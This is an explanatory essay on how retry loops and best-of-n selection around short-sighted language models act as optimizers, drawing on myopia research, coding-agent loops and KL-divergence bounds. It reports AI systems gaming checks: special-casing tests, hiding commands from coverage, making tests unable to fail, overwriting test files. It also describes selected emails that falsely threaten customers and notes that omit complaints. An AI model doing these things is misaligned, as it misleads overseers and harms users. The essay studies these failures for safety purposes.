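# Retry loops and best-of-n selection: how repeated sampling turns a short-sighted model into part of an optimizer

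## Short-sighted models and the loops built around them

A large language model can answer the same request differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. Programmers use this variation by calling the model several times, testing each output, and keeping one that does well. In best-of-n selection, they draw a fixed number of outputs, n, and keep the one with the highest score. In a retry loop, they draw outputs one at a time until one passes. Both methods are easy to build, need no access to the model's internals, and improve results when the test is good. They also select outputs for doing well on the test, whatever the model was aiming at when it wrote them. This matters for a long-standing idea in AI safety, which is to keep models short-sighted so that they never work toward distant goals.

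### Myopic models

A model is myopic if its training or design gives it no reason to care about anything after its current answer or episode. An episode is the single call or short task over which the model's objective runs. The definition is sharpest in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding its actions. An ordinary learner picks the action that maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

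Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, the later terms are the expected rewards from subsequent steps, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much those later rewards count. When γ is 0, every term except r₀ is zero, so the learner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the safety case for myopic agents, uses the example of a button that earns 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it, while a far-sighted one does not. Researchers want the agent to press it, even though it loses points overall, because holding back has the same structure as the deception they fear, in which a model sets aside its own aims and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. A model that never gives up present reward for future reward has no motive to deceive in this way, and usually none to resist shutdown.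 *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes myopic goals as often corrigible, meaning that they give an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown, but says that they weaken performance.

The essay on myopia lists several gaps in this argument. Suppose the agent expects its predecessor in the previous episode to reason the same way it does. If it presses, it should expect that the predecessor pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it should expect 0. So it may refrain without caring about the future at all. Myopia also does not determine the agent's goal, since any sequence of actions, however harmful, satisfies some myopic objective.

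Giving a model short-sighted rewards in training also does not guarantee that the finished model will have short-sighted motives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *MONA*, where their method rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will prove later. This removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps to succeed, but a model that got its "character" from another part of its training might attempt them anyway.

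*Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural-looking unit such as one game or one conversation, from the incentivized episode, the period that training actually pressures the model to optimize over. If a model's actions in one game change its reward in the next, and training reinforces those actions for that effect, the incentivized episode is longer than the game.

Even in the hopeful case, where a model aims at nothing beyond its current answer, we need to examine the program that calls it.

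### Four loops around one task

Suppose a programmer wants a function, `is_leap(year)`, that returns true for leap years and false for other years. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. She writes five tests, which require the function to return true for 1996, 2000 and 2024, and false for 1900 and 2023. Current models get this right on the first try, so here it stands in for a function hard enough that most attempts fail.

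The five tests are the check, which accepts, rejects or scores an output (papers often call it a "verifier"). A check can also be a proof checker, a person, or a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score outputs. The proxy is what the check measures, in this case agreement with the right answer on five particular years. The intended goal is what the programmer wanted, the right answer for every year. The scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model, runs the tests and decides whether to call the model again.

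Best-of-n is the simplest loop:

```
candidates = n separate outputs of model(task)
return the candidate with the highest check(candidate)
```

On each call, the model receives only the task. The scaffold keeps all n candidates and their scores until it picks one. Suppose the task is to write a leap-year function, and each candidate is scored on five tests. A function that returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4 passes four tests and fails on 1900. If one of the n candidates is correct, it passes all five and the scaffold picks it.

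Retry until pass needs even less memory:

```
repeat:
    answer = model(task)
until check(answer) passes
return answer
```

Again, the model gets only the task. The scaffold discards each failed attempt and stores nothing except perhaps a counter to limit retries.

A half-remembered fact about 1900 is enough to produce a function that returns true whenever 4 divides the year and the year is not 1900. This function passes all five tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100, which makes it a false acceptance, an output that passes the check and fails the intended goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 outputs the model gives on single calls (its base distribution), 90 fail some test, 8 are correct, and 2 contain the special case for 1900. Retry until pass draws from the ten that pass. The share of correct functions rises from 8 to 80 per cent, which is why people use the method.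 But wrong functions that pass the tests also become more common, rising from 2 to 20 per cent of the results, although the model is no more likely to write them on a single call than before.

Optimization pressure is how far selection shifts the outputs from the base distribution toward those the check favours. One standard measure is KL divergence, which gives in nats or bits how far one probability distribution lies from another. The example also shows a mild form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody selects on it. Before selection, the test score separates most of the bad functions from the good. Afterwards every function scores five out of five, so the programmer can no longer use the score to tell them apart. She would need a held-out test, such as the year 2100, that the loop never runs and that she uses only to judge the final output.

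In a feedback loop the scaffold passes the failures back:

```
notes = empty
repeat:
    answer = model(task, notes)
    result = check(answer)
    add answer and result to notes
until result is a pass
return answer
```

The model now gets its earlier attempts along with a message such as "`is_leap(1900)` returned true, expected false", and the scaffold keeps this growing record. Blind retries only filter the base distribution, while feedback changes what the model is likely to write next. The message can help a great deal by pointing to the forgotten rule about centuries. But it also supplies the exact year to special-case, and adding an exception for 1900 is a smaller edit than working out the rule. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for satisfying the letter of a check while missing its purpose. A model can do this without planning beyond the current call.

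The last loop keeps the best candidate so far and asks for improvements:

```
best = a first attempt
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = model(task, best)
    if check(candidate) > check(best):
        best = candidate
return best
```

Here the scaffold stores the best program so far and gives it to the model on each call, sometimes with its score, so no single call has to write the whole solution from scratch. A search for a leap-year function might start with one that always returns true, which passes three of the five tests. Checking divisibility by 4 raises the score to four, and handling 1900 raises it to five. But a new program replaces the best one only if it scores strictly higher, so the first function to pass all five tests stays. If that function handles 1900 as a special case, a correct function found later can't replace it.

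### Loops in ordinary use

All this would be a curiosity if people used language models one question at a time. Many programmers no longer do. The best-known loop goes back to July 2025, when Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published a technique named after a character in *The Simpsons*. Its purest form is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
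```

Each pass starts a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, on the same written instructions. The agent has no memory of earlier passes, so information carries over only through files: the specifications, a prioritized to-do list, notes on how to build the project, and the saved history of the code. Its instructions are to choose the most important item, implement it, run the relevant tests, update the list and save the work. Huntley used the technique to build a new programming language.

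In the terms above, Ralph is a feedback loop that keeps its notes on disk. The one-line script contains no check and no stopping rule. Tests and compilers reject bad code inside each pass, which Huntley calls "back pressure". Huntley himself watched the output, rewrote the instructions, often threw away the to-do list, and sometimes had to choose between rescuing a broken code base and resetting it. He also found that the agent tended to write placeholder code. He thinks this happened because training had rewarded models for code that compiles. That is a practitioner's guess, but the pattern matches the leap-year function, since compiling was a proxy for the intended goal of a working feature.

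AI Hero's *Tips for AI Coding with Ralph Wiggum* describes a clearer case. The user wanted tests for every command in a program. After three passes, the loop reported that it had finished all "user-facing" commands. It had skipped the ones labelled internal, which the user also used, and marked them so that the coverage measurement would ignore them.

The check varies widely even within this one technique. According to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an official Ralph plugin in December 2025. The plugin's instructions, quoted in *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, forbid the model to declare the task complete until it is, even if the model believes the task is impossible. The check is therefore the model's own statement that it has finished. Dex objects to the plugin for a different reason, arguing that the point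 of Ralph was to cut work into small pieces, each with a fresh context, and never to run forever.

By mid-2026, people who make coding tools were using loops themselves. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in an interview at an event presented by WorkOS that he had stopped prompting Claude himself: "My job is to write loops." In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’* that, according to Cherny, another Claude does the prompting in most Claude Code sessions. Cherny has a product to promote, but programmers outside Anthropic, including some who dislike the habit, describe it too.

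In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) distinguishes two loops. In the inner loop, which every coding agent has, the model calls tools and reads their results until it produces an answer. In the outer loop, a harness (his word for the scaffold around the agent) decides whether the task is finished. If not, the harness can continue the session, start a fresh one with different context, or hand the task to another machine. A session of the inner loop can last half an hour or more, and a model may plan over many steps within it. If the whole session is the episode, a myopic model's objective does not extend beyond it, and the outer loop determines whether and how work continues.

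Ronacher finds that outer loops work very well for translating code from one language to another, for performance experiments and for security scanning. He has had little success using them for code he means to keep. Models tend to respond to each local failure by adding a local defence, and when a loop repeats this, the program appears more robust but becomes harder to understand. He adds that the signal driving the loop only has to be useful enough to justify another round, and need not be objective.

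A script in *Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) shows how much of the work a scaffold can take over when repairing tests that fail intermittently. The script runs the full test suite, saves the logs, and gives Claude a digest of the failures, capped at 64 KiB. It then sends Claude's patch to a second model, Codex, for review. It stops after three clean runs in a row or twenty runs in total. Claude may not edit the script and doesn't need to know the run count. Codex's review caught one repair in which Claude had put the test conditions where the surrounding code could suppress any failure, so the test would have passed whether or not the program worked.

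Each call to Claude in this arrangement is a small job with a small context. The goal of three clean runs is set in the script, which keeps calling Claude until it gets them or runs out of attempts. If each call is short-sighted, is the whole loop short-sighted too?

Training experiments suggest that the effect of short-sightedness in a loop depends on the feedback that comes from outside. Farquhar and colleagues had a model write test cases and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, while myopic training with the same rewards avoided this and produced code that did better on held-out tests. They note that myopic training does not prevent one-step tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

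In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, without mentioning nationality, for a decision in the next step. When the overseer based its approval on running a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision, gaming over several steps returned, and the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Each update still optimized a single step, but the approval now reflected later consequences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a similar process in recommender systems. If a company trains a recommender myopically on a long-term measure such as total watch time, then repeatedly deploys it and retrains it on the results, it should in theory end up with the policy a far-sighted learner would have found.

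Unlike those cases, a retry loop changes only which outputs are kept, not the model. But it also checks what each output does and uses the result to determine what happens next. One line of argument holds that the danger lies in optimization, and that agency is only one means of optimizing. If so, a short-sighted model inside a persistent loop may be less reassuring than the same model alone.

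## Does the loop as a whole count as an optimizer?

Suppose a company uses a myopic model to write to customers whose subscriptions are about to lapse. In each call, the model tries only to write one good email. The scaffold collects twenty variants, sends each to 2,000 randomly chosen customers, waits 30 days, and picks the variant that brought in the most renewals to send to every customer from then on.

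Three of the twenty stand out. One has a subject line that hints at a prize. One falsely warns that the customer's files will disappear when the subscription ends. One lists what the customer has used the service for. With invented figures, they do as follows:

| Email | Clicked on the first day | Renewed within 30 days | Still paying after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Deletion warning | 18% | 15% | 7% |
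| Plain summary | 14% | 12% | 10% |

The loop keeps the deletion warning. It would have kept the prize email if the programmer had made the scaffold count first-day clicks, and the plain summary if she had made it wait a year. The model and the twenty emails are the same in all three cases.

The argument that this loop optimizes starts from the fact that selection needs no intent in the thing selected. The deletion warning could come from a model with no notion of renewals, which had met many such emails in its training text and wrote another. The loop nevertheless keeps it because of its outcome. Had the renewal figures come out differently, the scaffold would have kept a different email, although every word the model wrote would have been the same. In symbols, the scaffold returns

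e* = whichever of e₁, …, eₙ has the highest R₃₀(e)

where R₃₀ is the share of customers who renew within 30 days. R₃₀ appears nowhere in the model's input or in its objective. So the horizon of the whole depends on when the check measures the outcome, however short the model's own horizon is.

### A model that reaches for a loop

The blogger Veedrac uses a story to defend a more general claim in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The story's language model has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short shell script. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again to turn each idea into code, and runs whatever code comes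 back.

The user in the story doesn't run the script, but Veedrac describes what might happen if it ran. The script might crash or place many clumsy orders. Or one call might detect that the calls are badly coordinated and write code to fix that. Later calls might improve on the fix, until one branch of a growing tree of programs stores its results in a database and shuts the other branches down. All of this optimization happens in scripts and stored text outside the model, which stays as short-sighted as before. The part that makes the system an agent can be very crude, because it only has to "pump the optimality machine".

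The story is weak evidence. Nearly every step from a working script to a self-improving swarm depends on a "might", and a retry loop around a leap-year function won't become a swarm. A smaller claim does apply to ordinary loops: a script with no intelligence of its own can supply the persistence that a model lacks. Programmers already rely on this when they run Huntley's one-line Ralph loop, which is cruder than the script in the story.

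In the comments under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom may require dangerous equipment, but the result is just a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because a length leaves so little room for anything else, and that the danger grows with the breadth of the domain. This seems right, and it puts the email loop somewhere in the middle of the range. An email can threaten or lie, which a length can't, but it can't run commands on a computer.

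A reader, possibly the same one (the comments are unsigned), suggested why hard optimization would do harm. Human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, and pushing one quantity far from its usual value tends to change others too. Veedrac's example was a baseball optimized for speed, which at the extreme would also give off radiation. But the argument is about extreme optimization, and choosing the best of twenty emails is far from extreme.

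Another objection was to the claim that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", one reader's summary of the post, which Veedrac accepted. A critic called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, arguing that carrying out a plan takes thought throughout, so the intelligence can't all go into the planning, with the rest left to a system that carries out the plan without thinking. Veedrac answered that nothing in the story plans everything in advance. The model produces each step on demand, given what has happened so far, and being able to produce good steps is different from being the thing that enacts them. The disagreement wasn't settled. The critic admitted to not having read the post very carefully but stood by the objection, and also complained that the piece read more like a story than an argument.

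The objection is strong against blind loops, which do nothing between attempts except compare scores. A blind loop can pick one email out of twenty, but it can't run a campaign in which the third email depends on how people answered the second, because that requires thinking between steps. A feedback loop includes that thinking, since the model reads the results before it writes again. The clearest cases of optimization without agency are tasks that call for a single output that someone can judge as a whole.

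### What the definitions count

Whether the loop counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process generates many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end, and only that output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path through the world, so the missile can't undo a bad turn and try another.

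The leap-year loops are a plain kind of selection, because a failed function can be discarded with almost no consequences. Demski treats a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others, as the most basic selection process, and a weak one because it allows only one iteration. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats. Best-of-n and retry until pass are both filters, however many outputs they draw, because no attempt builds on an earlier one. The loop that keeps the best program and prompts the model to improve it is closer to natural selection.

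The email loop is harder to classify. It generates candidates and compares them, but real customers receive every variant, and the false warning frightens its 2,000 readers whether or not it is selected. Demski discusses a similar case, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Demski counts it as control because the gambler gets the good or bad result of each try as well as the information. A coding agent that changes a live system on every retry is in the same position. Someone who inspects only the accepted output of such a loop misses the effects of the rejected attempts.

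Demski notes that the fewer resources it takes to evaluate a candidate, the further a process can get by brute force. A unit test may run in milliseconds, so a scaffold can try thousands of mediocre candidates. If a check takes 30 days and 2,000 customers, the scaffold can try only a few, and the result depends mostly on how good the model's proposals are.

Demski also quotes a stricter definition from work on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run an optimization. It requires an optimizer to search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. This rules out a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything. Demski worries that it also rules out plants and much else that pursues complicated ends. Best-of-n fully satisfies the definition, because the candidates form the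 search space and the objective is a few lines of code in the scaffold. Anyone can check this by reading the script, but it is hard to tell whether a language model satisfies the definition on its own, because that depends on what happens inside the neural network.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior, regardless of its internal structure. Such a system tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still arrives at about 1.414. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion don't,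 because moving one of them changes where they come to rest.

Flint's test is easy to apply to the loops. If someone replaces a leap-year function with gibberish just before the tests run, the tests fail and the scaffold samples another. If someone corrupts the stored program in an improvement loop, the next decent candidate replaces it and the program continues to improve. Best-of-n is more fragile because it can survive the loss of a few candidates but can't repair its answer after returning it. A single model call has no tendency to recover.

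Flint also grades optimizing systems by retargetability, meaning whether a tiny change can send the system toward a different target. Loops are very retargetable. Changing 30 to 365 in the script makes the email loop favour different emails without any retraining, so a bad target is easy to correct but also easy to set by accident.

On this view, it is a mistake to ask which part of the loop does the optimizing. Flint discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a person's liver is an optimizer for money, given that the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint argues that the question has no answer, and that only the person together with the surrounding economy forms an optimizing system. Similarly, a myopic model can be part of a system that isn't myopic.

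It is easy for a loop to qualify as an optimizer, though. The leap-year loop passes both tests and is harmless, and Flint doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. A loop whose check accepted nearly everything would barely count, so the label is less informative than the strength of the selection, which depends on how many attempts the loop makes and what share of them pass.

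### Where the foresight comes from

Researchers who disagree about myopic training have come at the same question from the side of the model. Suppose training optimizes nothing but a supervisor's immediate approval of each action, which has to reflect, as in MONA, where the action is likely to lead. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s. Whatever M is, one can write down an ordinary reward

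R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A far-sighted learner with reward R then values every action exactly as the myopic learner does. If the approval now is 10, the best approval available next is 12, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8. The far-sighted learner adds the discounted value of what comes next, 10.8, and is back at 10. Critics conclude that myopic training doesn't by itself prevent long-range behaviour, because the foresight may simply have moved into the supervisor.

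Defenders reply that people are better at judging actions than at writing rewards. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, and a person judging each move would not have approved. Some critics are open to a compromise in which the supervisor judges each action only after the whole sequence has played out. This makes the judgments more accurate but gives the agent more chances to manipulate them. The email loop makes the same tradeoff through selection, because the scaffold waits and counts the results instead of relying on anyone to predict what an email will do.

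In a related dispute, one side argues that if a system reliably produces plans that achieve specific distant results, something in it must have reasoned about those results. On this view, it doesn't matter that the system is built from short-sighted parts, since transistors have no model of the future either. The other side answers that an optimizer can reason about distant consequences while caring only about its next action, for example when its goal is to imitate some safe process. They argue that such an optimizer would have no motive to deceive anyone. The first side replies that a good enough imitation of a process that would deceive will deceive too. The second side accepts this and proposes imitating only processes that wouldn't deceive.

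Trial and error fits neither position well. Nothing in the email loop needs to reason about day 30, because the loop waits until day 30 and uses the result. A loop can work without foresight when somebody can repeat the trial and tolerate most attempts failing. When one failure is final or the result takes decades, the loop needs foresight, and a short-sighted model in a retry loop is limited.

### An outer loop around short-sighted learners

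Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can undo the myopia of the learners inside it. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

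Defecting always gives half a point more immediate reward than cooperating, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner with γ set to 0 considers only immediate reward, so it should defect, and cooperation is a sign that myopia has failed. Policy-gradient learners trained without an outer loop almost never cooperated.

The researchers then added population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After every T steps, the outer loop ranks them by their latest reward, overwrites the bottom 20 per cent with copies of learners from the top 20 per cent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ at 0, but they often ended up cooperating when the population was large and T was small. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner,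 and a smaller T gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

A prediction task gave the same result. A program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs did not learn this trick under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training, which made their current guesses less accurate and later rounds easier to predict.

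The outer loop's longer horizon can't fully explain why the learners cooperated, because cooperation also appeared with T = 1, when the outer loop used only one step's reward at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, and so is probably collecting the higher reward that follows. They ran a control for each cause. With a different outer loop, which optimized the summed reward over T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. And Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0 and no outer loop, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

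Because of the correlation, the check in the email example can reward effects that take longer to appear than the delay before it takes its measurement. If one style of email goes to the same customers month after month, a check that counts only this week's renewals still rewards that style for whatever its earlier emails did to those customers.

The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a rival in the rankings. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, although with ten learners and T = 1, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

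In a more elaborate simulation, a news recommender learns to predict clicks. Showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users with little interest in what they see come back less often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests shifted faster. The outer loop added to the shift only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit it. Swapping made no significant difference to the shift. The researchers think it is unsuited to this task because the simulated audiences diverge, so the best recommendation for one is no longer the best for another. The simulation produces some shift by design, but the outer loop increased it without any change in how performance was measured.

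Unlike a retry loop, population-based training changes the learners by copying the winners' parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a short-sighted objective inside a loop doesn't constrain the selection outside it, but it doesn't show how much selection can achieve with a frozen model.

### What short-sightedness still prevents

The case against worrying about blind loops is strong, because the attempts are independent. The call that writes the twelfth email has no access to the eleventh, so the model can't use one email to set up another, and a scheme that needs two attempts to work together can arise only by luck. The loop also can't return anything that the model couldn't write on a single call. If the model never invents deletion warnings, no number of retries will produce one, and if it invents them once in a million calls, a loop of twenty will almost certainly not produce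 one either. A large sample of the model's single outputs therefore shows the kinds of output that a short loop is likely to return, but not how often it will return each.

Each attempt also has no incentive to make sure the next one happens. A far-sighted agent pursuing renewals at day 30 would have reason to stop the programmer from switching it off on day 10, and to hide complaints that might lead her to do so. The loop has no such incentive, and she can stop it by pressing a key. She can also read its target in the script, whereas nobody can yet read a trained model's goals that way.

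Feedback and memory undo much of this. Once the scaffold shows the model its earlier emails with their renewal figures, the attempts are no longer independent. Shown that the deletion warning got 15 per cent, the model writes a sharper one because it was asked for a better email. The warnings escalate without being planned in any single call. After twelve rounds of results, the model may also write things it would hardly ever write on a fresh request. A loop that keeps the best version can accumulate small, ordinary edits into an email that no single call would have produced, and program searches have found exploits without any instruction to look for them. An auditor who has seen only single outputs therefore knows much less about what the loop will return.

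The point about stakes holds up better. A myopic model that reads a file of notes still has no reason to help the next call that reads it. But selection can produce the behavior that such a motive would produce. If notes carry over from round to round, and the scaffold copies the notes from the campaigns with the most renewals, a line such as "leave complaints out of the weekly summary" could spread because campaigns with that line run longer before anyone intervenes. Krueger and colleagues saw cooperation spread in a similar way among learners that had no reason to cooperate. They selected parameters rather than notes, so this is an extrapolation, and the effect would take many rounds.

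Myopia still protects against harm that requires one call to give something up for the sake of a later one, such as holding back during a test, planting a message for a successor or resisting shutdown. A programmer who knew her model was myopic could reasonably worry less about these, but not about the deletion warning, which a single call can produce without a plan and which scores well. She would catch it only with a better check or by reading the winning email herself.

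## How strongly repeated attempts select: the mathematics

A blind loop can return only outputs the model could have written in a single call, but it changes how often it returns each one. If the attempts are independent, we can calculate that change with simple algebra.

### What best-of-n returns

Rank every output the model might give by its score, and assume for now that no two scores tie. Let F(y) be the chance that a single call scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. So the chance that best-of-n returns y itself is

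Pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula and apply it to a model with three possible outputs. A single call returns the worst output 30 per cent of the time, the middle one 60 per cent and the best 10 per cent. With n = 4, the probability of the worst output falls to 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. The probability of the middle one becomes 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 64.8 per cent, and that of the best rises to 34.4 per cent.

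The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average of log(Pₙ(y)/P(y)) over the outputs the loop returns, where Pₙ(y) is the probability that the loop returns y and P(y) is the probability of y on a single call. Here it is 0.45 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

For a model with a vast number of possible outputs, it is easier to work with percentiles. Write u for the share of the base distribution that an output outscores. On one call, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a percentile below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of

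log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1)·log u

Under that density log u averages −1/n, which leaves log n − (n − 1)/n. This result doesn't depend on the model or the scorer. The selected output outscores a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh one is the best of the n + 1 independent draws with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Attempts (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | In bits | Outscores a fresh output, at most |
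|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 99.99% |

Optimization pressure therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, n. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million. A shift of 20 nats would take more than a billion attempts for every answer.

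A cleverer way of choosing among the draws would not avoid this limit. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) examines how many independent draws are needed to imitate a target distribution by picking one of them, using any rule. If only the target's KL divergence from the base is known, the number needed grows exponentially with that divergence, and the paper proves that this is essentially the best possible.

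Scores rise even more slowly than the divergence. Experimenters had noticed that the gain in average score grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that the gain is at most σ√(2·KL) when extreme scores are about as rare as in a bell curve, or rarer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores (strictly, a parameter that plays this role). The limit is 2.7σ for 100 attempts and 4.1σ for 10,000, though a base distribution with fatter tails could exceed it. These results apply to the score that the check gives, and true quality may rise less, or fall, when the scorer is flawed.

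### When the bound is loose

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence for years. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. After a few draws, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so more draws change little. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing.

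The formula is accurate when the loop is unlikely to draw the same output twice. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for a hundred drafts of a long email. The error can be large for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, and found the formula loose even at about 20 draws. In a case where the best output had a probability of one in 10,000 and four others shared the remaining probability, the divergence levelled off early and rose again only at around 10,000 draws, when the loop began to produce the best output.

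Ties also make the bound loose, because extra draws strengthen selection only while the check scores the top outputs differently. In the leap-year example, a tenth of the model's functions pass all five tests. Once the loop has drawn one of them, further draws can at best tie with it, so best-of-n becomes a random choice among passing functions. Its divergence stays below log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n is.

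### Retrying until something passes

Let p be the acceptance rate, the chance that the check accepts the output of a single call. The loop returns an acceptable output y on attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k gives y. This has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹·P(y). Summing over k gives P(y)/p, the probability that the loop returns y.

By the definition of conditional probability, retrying until an output passes samples exactly from the base distribution conditioned on acceptance. This removes the rejected outputs and multiplies the probability of every other output by 1/p, where p is the probability that a single attempt passes. The loop needs 1/p attempts on average. In the leap-year example p is 0.1, so the loop needs ten attempts on average and every passing function becomes ten times as common. Because the factor is the same for every returned output, the KL divergence from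 the base distribution is exactly log(1/p).

The number of attempts has dropped out. For a given task, a function that passes on attempt 500 is no more likely to be a false acceptance than one that passes on the first attempt. A programmer who raises the retry limit from 20 to 2,000 makes it more likely that she gets an answer, but she doesn't change the mix of answers she might get. To push harder she has to make the check stricter. (Across many different tasks a late pass is still a bad sign, because it suggests that p is low.)

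She can also estimate the pressure without knowing p. Beirami and colleagues, who call this loop "rewind-and-repeat", prove that if the first pass comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL divergence on average. For example, a first pass on the fourth attempt gives an estimate of 1.83 nats. Estimates from single runs are noisy, but averaging them over many runs of the same task gives a good estimate.

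Suppose instead that the check gives a fine-grained score and the programmer accepts anything in the top tenth. The loop makes ten attempts on average, shifts the distribution by 2.3 nats, and returns an output that outscores a fresh one 95 per cent of the time. Best-of-10 also uses ten attempts, but it shifts the distribution by only 1.4 nats and wins about 91 per cent of the time. Reaching 2.3 nats takes best-of-26, which wins 96 per cent of the time. Best-of-n achieves a slightly higher score for a given shift, while retrying achieves a higher score for a given amount of computing. They differ because a threshold treats all outputs above it alike, whereas best-of-n favours the highest scores.

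### How far a rare output can rise

KL divergence is an average, but assessing the risk of a rare disaster requires a limit on how much selection can raise the probability of one kind of output. Suppose a single call produces a harmful output with probability d. A loop can only return an output it has drawn, and n draws contain nd harmful outputs on average, so best-of-n returns a harmful output with probability at most nd. If each call passes the check with probability p, retrying until one passes takes 1/p draws on average, so the limit is d/p. Both limits apply to single outputs and to whole classes of outputs, however the check scores them.

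Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's functions contains code that overwrites the test file so that every test passes. This is the worst case for a check, because the check always accepts the harmful function and could well score it highest. The table compares best-of-n with a retry loop whose acceptance rate, including functions that tamper with the tests, is 1/n, so both make n attempts on average.

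| Average attempts | Best-of-n returns tampering | Retry until pass returns tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

These figures are reassuring for small loops. Best-of-4 raises the tampering rate from one in 10,000 to at most four in 10,000, whatever the scorer. But the limits weaken as tasks get harder. Tampering accounts for about one accepted function in a thousand when an honest solution turns up once in ten attempts, and about one in eleven when it turns up once in a thousand.

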